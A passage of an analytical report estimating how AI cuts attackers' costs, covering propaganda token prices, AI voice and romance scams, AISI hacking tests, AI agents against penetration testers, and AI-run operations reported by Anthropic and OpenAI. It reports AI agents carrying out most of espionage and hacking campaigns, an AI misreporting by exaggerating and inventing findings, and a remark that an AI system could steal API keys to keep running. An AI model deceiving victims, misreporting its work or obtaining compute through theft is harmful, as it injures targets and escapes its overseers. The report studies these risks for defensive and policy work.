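| $60 | GPT-4 in 2023 (Musser) | $438,000 |
| $15 | Cohere in 2023 (Musser) | $109,500 |
| $5 | Assumption | $36,500 |
| $0.85 | Claude Opus 4.5 (AISI) | $6,200 |
| $0.46 | GLM-5.2 (AISI) | $3,400 |
| $0.012 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | $87 |

The figures in the last three rows are probably too low for propaganda. They come from hacking tests, in which a model mostly rereads earlier text, and companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Even at GPT-4's old price, though, the tokens would cost well under a third of the lowest estimate for the writers' wages.

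An operator with an open-weight model could run it on rented or purchased processors. Twenty million tokens a day is about 230 a second. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of a model's parameters, so at that rate a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 14 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor introduced in 2022, is rated at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second.

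Memory speed is a tighter limit, because the processor has to read all the parameters each time it adds a token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 30 gigabytes. An H100 can read a little over 3,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read them all about 100 times a second. If it wrote one post at a time, it would produce only about 100 tokens a second, but it can add a token to many posts on each pass. With 20 posts in progress, its theoretical limit is about 2,000 tokens a second. One processor should be enough even at a quarter of that speed. At a hypothetical rent of $3 an hour, it would cost $72 a day, close to the $100 estimate.

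Holding a trillion-parameter model in memory would take at least 13 such processors, which would cost more than $900 a day to rent. An operator who wanted a model that large would do better to buy tokens from a company that shares its processors among many customers. Either way, the work takes little compute. A limit on compute would have to be as low as one or two processors to stop an AI system from replacing 400 writers.

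### What the token bill leaves out

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, list four things a propagandist needs: a suitable model, reliable access to it, posts that reach people, and an effect on at least some of those people. The $36,500 covers only the model's output.

Accounts could easily cost more than the tokens. If each account made five posts a day, the operation would need 4,000 accounts. Replacing all of them every month would cost between $3,800 and $49,000 a year, at the average prices the Cambridge researchers found for Meta and WhatsApp accounts.

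Supervision could cost far more than either. Given Musser's range for *α*, reviewing every post would require 40 to 200 people, whose wages would total $165,000 to $5.6 million a year. An operator who checked one post in 100 would need only one or two reviewers, but some of the unchecked posts would be absurd or would reveal that a machine had written them.

Getting people's attention is probably the hardest part of changing voters' minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what it costs to change a voter's mind. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total, talking to a chatbot about a political issue was about as persuasive as watching a video made by people. In the first experiment, support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points immediately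 afterwards and was still about 5 points higher a month later.

These participants had agreed to take part in a study. Chen and colleagues then measured what it cost to get other people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of inference, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind for at least a month, each persuaded voter cost $74. Paying people $1 each to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, reduced it to $48. When people were not paid, inference was about 1% of the cost.

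Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which makes chatbots look cheaper, but their assumptions favor chatbots. They assumed that a real advertisement has 1% of the effect measured in the experiment, while a real chatbot has all of it. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertising would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

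Chatbot persuasion is also hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would win around 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. At the same cost per view, this would cost about $4 million. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, also concludes that the main limit on scale is the expense of getting voters to engage. Neither estimate covers a model that joins conversations people are already having, or a chatbot they consult every day and trust.

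### Scam calls and false friendships

Fraudsters gain more from cheap conversation because they need only a few people to believe them. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, to a web browser and had it attempt five kinds of telephone scam, five times each, on real websites. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per successful call.

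That average excludes the calls that failed. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the formula gives higher figures:

| Scam | Success rate | Cost of a successful call | Cost per success, including failures | Cost per hour on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 40% | $0.12 | $0.30 | $3.50 |
| Gmail password theft | 60% | $0.28 | $0.47 | $9 |
| Instagram password theft | 40% | $0.19 | $0.48 | $9 |
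| Bank transfer | 20% | $2.51 | $12.55 | $49 |
| Fake tax official | 20% | $0.17 | $0.85 | $7 |

In 2024, most of the scams cost about the same with the AI as with people hired at Conti's wages of $6 to $13 an hour. The bank transfer cost several times more with the AI, because the AI had to process long web pages. Its advantage was that a fraudster could run 1,000 copies without hiring or housing anyone.

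The success rates are weak evidence of how real victims would respond, because the researchers played the victims themselves and believed whatever the AI told them. In many of the scams, the AI failed mostly because it misheard a username or password. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes later controlled experiments by other researchers, in which a similar system called ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

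Slower frauds depend on a friendship that lasts for weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and won their trust, using scripts and detailed playbooks. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and money launderers. Once a target trusted the worker, senior staff took over and got the money.

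Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. They reported trusting the AI more, and 46% complied with a request from it, compared with 18% for the human. The trial was small, and real scams take longer and scammers ask for much more. Still, it gives no reason to think that AI would be worse than the workers at building trust.

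We can use these figures to adapt the earlier estimate of a scam worker's cost to AI. If replacing one worker takes 80 million tokens a year, the tokens would cost $400 at $5 per million. That allows more than 5,000 tokens for each of the 15,000 people the worker would contact. Each worker also needs about 0.15 senior staff, which would add $3,600 a year if senior staff earned $2,000 a month each.

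| Per worker replaced, per year | Human conversations | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | $12,000 to $24,000 | $400 |
| Accounts | $750 | $750 |
| Senior staff | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Total before laundering | $16,350 to $28,350 | $4,750 |
| Victims' losses per dollar spent, if losses are $128,000 | 4.5 to 8 | 27 |

On these assumptions, taking $1 billion in a year would cost about $37 million, compared with $130 million to $220 million when people hold the conversations. The operation would still need nearly 1,200 senior staff, whose pay would make up three quarters of the cost. If AI could do their work too, the cost would fall to about $9 million before laundering. Using ten times as many tokens would add only $3,600 per worker replaced, so the total depends much more on how many people the operation still needs than on the price of tokens.

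### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking is easier to compare, because testers can give people and models the same job. AISI's hacking tests include "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. At $60 an hour, a typical American rate for this kind of work, the expert would cost about $1,200.

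One attempt at this test cost between $1.19 and $85, based on AISI's prices for 100 million tokens, and the models usually got stuck before the end. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Opus 4.5 got about as far, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. If a model never finishes, its cost per success is infinite.

Newer models do finish. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same test on Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven of ten. They give no prices, but the formula shows what an attempt could cost before a human expert who always succeeds became cheaper:

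- at a 10% success rate, $120
- at a 60% success rate, $720
- at a 70% success rate, $840

If an attempt with the best models cost $85, each success would cost between $121 and $142, about a tenth of the expert's price. Those models may well be more expensive than Opus 4.5, but they could cost eight times as much per attempt and still be cheaper than the expert.

A real attack would be harder. The simulated network has no defenders, the models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a route through the network. The models also start with access to the network, which real attackers have to steal, buy or trick someone into giving them.

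AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more realistic test, run on a copy of AISI's own research platform with its usual defenses switched on. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. A basic alarm system missed the activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it as suspicious.

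The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens over two weeks. One engineer working full time for those weeks at $60 an hour would have cost $4,800, and staff from three teams took part. Asking a model to read the platform's source code was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort the serious problems from the false alarms. An attacker could skip some of that work by trying everything the model suggested, at a higher risk of detection.

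### AI agents against professional testers

The best direct comparison with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. Ten of them each spent up to ten hours on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers ran several AI agents on the same network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which splits the work among several copies of a model.

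One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 for a professional. Another version cost $18 an hour and came seventh of the 15 participants in the ranking.

| Participant | Cost per hour | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, second-placed version | $59 | 9 | $66 |
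| Average professional | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Top-ranked professional | $60 | 13 | $46 |

Counting findings doesn't account for their severity or difficulty, which the official scores included. It also leaves out the time needed to reject false reports. Five of the cheaper version's 11 reports were wrong, as were two of the other version's. A researcher watched the agents throughout for safety, and paying a professional for each hour of testing would have cost more than the saving.

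For a criminal group, AI looks even more expensive compared with human labor. A tester as good as the average professional, paid at the top of Conti's range, would cost about $18 per finding, less than either version of ARTEMIS. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, though this helped the human testers as well as the AI. Both versions of ARTEMIS used models from 2025 that are now well behind the best.

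### Paying for the searches that find nothing

Most searches for unknown flaws in software fail, and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding them that the company initially gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the costs.

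Researchers spent just under $20,000 on about 1,000 attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The attempt that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. It leaves out the failures, as the budget of a famous attack does. The attempts also produced several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 in all, each cost about $500.

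Several hundred attempts to find flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several. In another case, the model turned a publicly known flaw into a working exploit in half a day for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues say the model has written exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. Two weeks of a tester's work at $60 an hour would cost $4,800.

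These sums exclude some human work, such as that of the security professionals Anthropic hired to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. An attacker who can test an exploit directly needs less checking, but many of the flaws would be useless to an attacker. The OpenBSD flaw lets someone crash a computer but not take it over, and the model failed to turn some other flaws into working exploits.

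On RAND's scale, $20,000 is twice the maximum budget of a professional hacker working alone and 2% of the maximum for a well-known criminal group. An attacker using a model like Mythos Preview might be able to make an exploit comparable to the leaked one used in WannaCry for tens of thousands of dollars, although none of the published costs are for exactly that kind of exploit.

### Falling prices and longer tasks

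The price of a given ability is falling quickly. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved, so the prices are per success. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later with similar overall performance, cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The price fell by a factor of 45 in the first comparison and 2.5 in the second. Companies may set prices below their costs to win customers, so prices can fall faster than the technology improves. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to separate the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from the effect of better algorithms, and find that algorithms account for part of the fall.

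In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that looking only at falling prices is misleading, because the longest tasks AI can do may be getting more expensive. He used data from METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Ord divided the cost of reaching each time horizon by its length to get an hourly rate he could compare with about $120 for a human software engineer.

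At their cheapest, the models Ord examined cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. The rate rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could do. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as models took on longer tasks, so AI might be able to do a job long before it could do it at a reasonable price.

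Ord warned that he had data for only a few models and that his cost estimates for OpenAI's might be several times too high. A more serious problem is that his method bases hourly rates on the spending limit per task, which can be far more than a typical task costs. Suppose a model reaches a two-hour time horizon only with a limit of $240 per task, which gives a rate of $120 an hour. The typical two-hour task might cost just $10, or $5 an hour, with the high limit needed only for a few eight-hour tasks that raise the model's overall result. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* also disputes that rising costs explain recent progress. On the evidence so far, Ord is probably wrong about how expensive typical tasks are, but right that spending more on a model eventually brings little improvement.

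METR (2026) defines an "expenditure horizon" as the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI. It measured this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the expenditure horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Contestants had already found the easy improvements, and METR did not test the newest models, so the figures may be much higher now.

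For an attacker, the saving therefore depends on whether the work divides into short tasks. RAND's budget of up to $1 million for a criminal group pays for roughly 10,000 hours of skilled work. AISI's attempts at a job that would take a person 20 hours cost $85 each, or about $4.25 per hour of human work. At that rate, 10,000 hours of work would cost around $42,500 if the AI succeeded as often as people do. At Ord's rate for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, the same work would cost $1.2 million, which is more than hiring people.

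METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to expect a cost above the lower figure. Its test tasks are tidier than real work, and AI does less well when instructions are vague or other people are involved. But the higher figure would not last if prices kept falling. At the slower of the two rates in AISI's comparisons, a factor of 2.5 every four months, $1.2 million of AI work would cost about $77,000 a year later.

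## Have real attackers replaced people with AI?

Tests show how much labor AI could save attackers, but not whether real attackers have saved that much. Most of the evidence of this comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. In several operations since 2025, AI did most of the hands-on work, while people still made the main decisions and did a few jobs that software could not do.

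### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an attempt to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group ran many copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once, and these copies did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

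People did the remaining 10% to 20%. They chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

If people would otherwise have done all of Claude's work, each operator was doing the work of five to ten people. At that rate, one or two operators could do the work of the ten professionals in RAND's typical criminal group. This probably overstates the saving. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so some of its work was useless and the operators had to check the rest. The estimate also leaves out the labor of building the system. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards.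 A new two-person group with the same model might have achieved much less.

An earlier case from 2025 is closer to that situation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to try to extort 17 organizations in one month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. The criminal directed the work much more closely than the spies did.

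### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them had very different aims and results:

| Operators | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacker with political motives | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations | Got inside at least 14 |
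| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, number unknown | Many companies, including one software provider | Took data belonging to about 200 of that provider's customers |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency, staff unknown | Readers on six continents | About 70 false news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but little real engagement |

The hacker took a mailbox of 15,000 messages and records of party members and donors. The hacker also built a search engine that combined this material with data from older leaks, so anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. This could put those people in danger, but the harm is hard to express in money.

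ShinyHunters is known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. After breaking into the software provider, one of its affiliates also took login credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But the number of victims is a poor measure of AI's contribution, because access to all 200 customers came through one supplier. The makers of NotPetya also reached Ukrainian businesses through a single accounting program in 2017, without AI agents.

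The labor saving is clearest for the advertising agency. If a writer needed an hour per article, 8,913 articles would take about four and a half years of full-time work. If each article used 5,000 tokens at $5 per million, the tokens would cost about $220. The agency had more than 300 accounts on X to promote the articles, but Anthropic found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network. It put the operation in category 2 of Nimmo's Breakout Scale.

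Anthropic stopped this operation early, which may partly explain its small audience. But most of the influence content Anthropic found elsewhere also drew little or no real engagement. The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media that already had an audience.

### Running on someone else's account

The political hacker paid nothing for AI because the month-long campaign ran on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model and bill the customer who owns the key. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and switched to victims' keys after obtaining them. The attacker also sought access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. In all three cases, Anthropic found that the keys came from its customers' systems and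 not its own.

An attacker with stolen keys gets compute for free, but this may not save much money. At the price AISI calculated for Claude Opus 4.5, a billion tokens would cost about $850. The disguise may matter more, because the activity appears under a paying customer's name and the attacker doesn't have to pass an identity check. A stolen key works only until someone notices and cancels it, but a month was long enough for the hacker to do a lot of damage. An AI system that could steal keys could also get compute this way, so having no money would not necessarily stop it from running.

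Fraudulent accounts can supply far more compute. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which used them to help train its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. The case shows how much compute an organization can obtain after a provider tries to cut it off, though Alibaba has much more money than a criminal gang and may have spent a good deal on these accounts.

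### Operations that still hired people

A Chinese studio used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or about 169,000 messages a day. If one person could handle a message a minute for eight hours, the work would have taken about 350 people a day. At 1,000 tokens per message and $5 per million tokens, the messages would have cost about $11,800 for the two weeks, or 47 cents per user.

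The studio still hired people because users wanted live video calls and social media contacts that Claude could not provide. It mixed about one real person into users' feeds for every three AI personas. If that ratio applied to the whole operation, there were nearly 1,600 real people, though they were gig workers and many may have worked only a few hours. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers.

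Scam compounds seem to have changed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient without reorganizing around it. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance, investment and fake police scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Captive workers cost the compounds very little, so replacing them with AI saves less than replacing willing staff would.

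One of the most successful influence operations also relied on human writers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign built around a fake research center in Latin America. OpenAI put the campaign in category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees seem to have written much of the center's published research, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

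In the Central African Republic, a Russian operative used Claude to manage staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required political loyalty, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to fire. The operation broadcast daily on an FM radio station, so it needed presenters and journalists as well as written material.

State surveillance provides stronger evidence that AI has replaced people. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic gives no staff numbers for either period. In Mali, a consultant working alone used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The state supplied access to phone networks, which the consultant could not have bought.

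### The attack on Taiwan's government

The best-known case from outside the AI companies is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). It also spread beyond its first targets to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

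Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, said the agents decided what to do next without human intervention. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called the attack a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking. The ministry also said the affected agencies had "handled" the attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

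These accounts are compatible if people prepared the attack and AI carried out most of it. In Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a security executive points out that people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream itself said making such a system work takes more effort than just running a model. Nobody has published how many people were involved or how long they prepared. The detailed account rests on Dream's analysis of files it found online, and Dream sells protection against such attacks.

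Two other cases suggest that small or little-known groups can build similar tools. Trend Micro, another security company, found that a group supported by an AI agent compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around the start of 2026. Tenable describes a Chinese-speaking operator who worked alone and used AI to search for vulnerable systems automatically. That operator's confirmed data thefts, from three targets, involved manual work.

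### How far to trust these cases

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse. As with famous past attacks, the failed attempts are missing, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed or what a success costs on average.

Each company also sees only the activity on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary tools. The dating studio used other developers' models for pictures and suggested replies. The attackers in Taiwan used open models, which they could run without a developer watching. The published cases therefore probably miss much of the AI use, especially by careful attackers.

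Headcounts are uncertain because a company sees accounts and must infer who uses them. One propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, and a team could share one. Anthropic may have good reasons for concluding that one person attacked the 42 political targets, but it cannot see helpers who never used Claude.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without AI. Anthropic judges that several of these campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled operators, but it has no comparable attacks made without AI to check this against. Small groups could already do enormous damage before AI agents could run much of an attack, as in the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare. The volume of work is better evidence that AI replaced labor than the number of victims is. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sustained several operations a second, which no small team could have done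 by hand.

The cases also lag somewhat behind the technology. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Those models have stronger safeguards against being used for hacking, so it is unclear how much more an attacker could have done with them.

More AI autonomy did not reliably mean more harm. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. It also found that people still chose targets, reviewed results and turned stolen data into money. No published account of these attacks estimates damage near $1 billion, although the cost of stolen personal data may take years to appear.

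Anthropic expects AI to make attacks cheaper while the potential gain stays about the same, so that attackers pursue targets that were not previously worth the effort. Most of the additional attacks would probably cause modest losses, but attackers could also spend less for the same chance of causing a rare disaster. In the earlier hypothetical, an attacker spent $3.45 million for an even chance of causing at least one $500 million disaster. If AI cut the cost of each attempt by 80% to 90% without changing its chance of success, the same chance would cost $345,000 to $690,000.

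## When money is not the obstacle, what is?

An attacker's budget predicts harm only if money is what the attacker lacks. Even if AI makes each attempt very cheap, the attacker still has to reach the target and know what to do there. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but never produced a working biological weapon.

### A test for what an attacker lacks

To find out, take one attacker and one harm, multiply a single input by ten, leave the other inputs alone, and ask whether success becomes much more likely. A harm is resource-gated if more money, compute or labor has this effect. It is access-gated if the attacker needs to reach more systems, materials, places or people, and skill-gated if the attacker needs knowledge or practiced ability that few people have. If *P*(*m*, *a*, *s*) is the chance of success with resources *m*, access *a* and skill *s*, a harm is resource-gated when

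*P*(10*m*, *a*, *s*) is much larger than *P*(*m*, *a*, *s*)

When attackers start with a low chance of success, a "much larger" chance can mean one at least twice as high. Skill has no unit of measurement, so a workable substitute is to imagine the same number of people with ten times as much relevant experience.

Investment fraud is limited by resources. At USIP's assumed rate, ten workers would take about $1.3 million in a year and 100 would take $12.8 million. A goal of $10 million a year is therefore almost impossible for a group of ten but becomes realistic with ten times the staff.

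The attack on Change Healthcare depended on access, because extra staff could not have got in without a password. If one stolen login in 100 opened an important system with no second check, an attacker with ten logins would have about a 10% chance of getting in somewhere, and an attacker with 100 would have a 63% chance.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program was limited by a lack of skill. Iraq spent at least eight times as much on its program and produced only ineffective bombs, so a larger budget might not have helped Aum either, but people with more laboratory experience probably would have.

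The obstacle depends on what the attacker already has. The man who could not afford a plane ticket for his own plot lacked money, but someone with $10,000 would have lacked something else. Testing one resource at a time can also miss an obstacle when an attacker lacks two things. Someone with neither a laboratory nor the training to use one gains little from getting either alone, so each would look unimportant.

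### What access and skill cost to buy

The test holds the other inputs fixed, but attackers can often trade one for another. For example, they can buy access to a company's network from initial access brokers, hackers who break in and sell the way in. The average price of this access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to an oversupply of cheap access with limited uses.

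Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) seems to contradict this. The average asking price was $113,275 in the second half of 2025, compared with $2,726 a year earlier. But Rapid7, another security company, had added two forums to its sample. Prices on one were far higher than anywhere else, and the average on the other was about $6,400. In the earlier data, 39% of offers were between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

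Access to a company usually costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars if the buyer doesn't mind which company it is. The $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a hacker working alone would buy access to 22 companies at $439 each. Access to a particular company may not be for sale, and if it is, it may cost far more because brokers charge more for larger victims.

Undisclosed software flaws are more expensive, with Zerodium advertising prices of up to $2.5 million. AI may be lowering their value. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) proposes calling a secret flaw a "half-day" if it is in software that people now routinely search with AI. The flaw is still worth something, but buyers will probably pay less for it because its owner can no longer count on being the only one who knows about it.

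Money can also buy skill, since groups like Conti hire skilled people. Skill can in turn bring in money and compute. North Korean hackers turned access to Binance into billions of dollars, and other attackers have used stolen API keys to get free compute.

### Getting skill from a model

AI offers another way to get skill. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of work that only a few highly trained people could previously do. In one, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was worth watching. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical sample of 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

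In another test, models estimated where photographs were taken. Mythos Preview's median error over 6,000 photos was 37 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game based on the same skill, have a median error of 151 km, though they work from different pictures and can look around the scene. The open-weight model Kimi K3 had an error of 385 km, worse than the experts but much better than casual players. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time does more than secrecy to protect many people from being found.

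Models did less well at writing guidance software for simulated drones. Software by the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit an easily visible parked car on 80% of launches but succeeded on only 20% across all nine settings. The rates for Kimi K3 were 15% and 1.6%.

The social media accounts and drone flights were simulated, and Anthropic did not measure how much better a person does with a model's help. It considers the drone results a minimum because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. The tests are good evidence that a small group can now get some expert work done without hiring an expert, but weaker evidence that the group could build a working weapon.

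### Where conversion stops

Hands-on practice is one input that is hard to get with either money or AI. Anthropic says there is no substitute for testing in hardware if a weapon has to work reliably on a battlefield, and Richard Danzig made a similar point about laboratory experience after studying Aum Shinrikyo. A model should shorten the learning by explaining procedures and suggesting what went wrong, but someone still has to do the work and make the mistakes.

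Physical materials are another, as with the Manhattan Project's fissile material. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

Trusted positions, such as Bruce Ivins's job at the army institute, can rarely be bought, but attackers can sometimes bribe or deceive a person who already has one. An AI system may not need to bribe or deceive anyone, since companies give AI tools passwords and internal access to make them useful. The Binance hackers exploited one of these tools.

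More money can't easily shorten the time an operation spends waiting. If an operation needs 100 days of work and 50 days of waiting, ten times as many workers could at best cut the total from 150 days to 60. The Binance hackers, for instance, had to wait until the right engineer was looking for a job.

### What limited each case

The table's last column gives the input that another attacker with the same money would probably have found hardest to replace. These are judgments, and some are debatable. Most of the cyberattack costs are based on assumed team sizes.

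| Case | Cost | People | Damage | Hardest input to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lakhta, per year | About $12 million | Hundreds | No detectable effect on votes through Twitter | An audience that believed the posts |
| WannaCry | $8,000 to $1 million | One charged, others alleged | $4 billion to $8 billion | Access: a leaked exploit |
| NotPetya | $300,000 to $10 million | Six charged | $2.3 billion to $10 billion | Access: the same exploit and a software maker's customers |
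| Change Healthcare | $10,000 to $1 million | Unknown | $3.1 billion | Access: a working login |
| Binance | $200,000 to $4 million | Unknown | $3.5 billion to $6.3 billion | Access: the staff who managed the wallets |
| Rimasauskas's invoice fraud | Up to $1 million | One convicted | Over $120 million | Access: companies that owed one supplier millions |
| Conti, two years | $12 million to $31 million | About 100 on salary | $78 million to $1.85 billion | Labor |
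| Investment fraud, modeled for one year | $100 million to $194 million | 7,800 | $1 billion | Labor |
| September 11 | $400,000 to $500,000 | 19 hijackers and a few helpers | Nearly 3,000 deaths, $33 billion to $36 billion in New York | People willing to die |
| London bombings | Under £8,000 | Four | 52 deaths | People willing to die |
| Ukraine's airfield attack | About $3 million, mostly labor | Unknown | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Access: a route to the airfields |
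| Stuxnet | $500,000 to $1 billion | Core team of five to ten | Damaged centrifuges | Access and skill: knowledge of one plant |
| Aum's biological program | About $10 million | Unknown | None known | Skill |
| Anthrax letters | Perhaps almost nothing | One, according to the Justice Department | Five deaths, 17 people ill | Access and skill: a laboratory and training |
| Manhattan Project | $1.89 billion | About 500,000 | Over 100,000 deaths | Money and labor: plants to make the material |

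Access was at least part of the limit in eight of the table's 15 cases. Money or ordinary labor was the main limit in three, and only one of those, the Manhattan Project, needed the money or labor mainly for physical production rather than work at a keyboard. But most of the attackers in the table succeeded, so it leaves out people who gave up because they could not afford to start.

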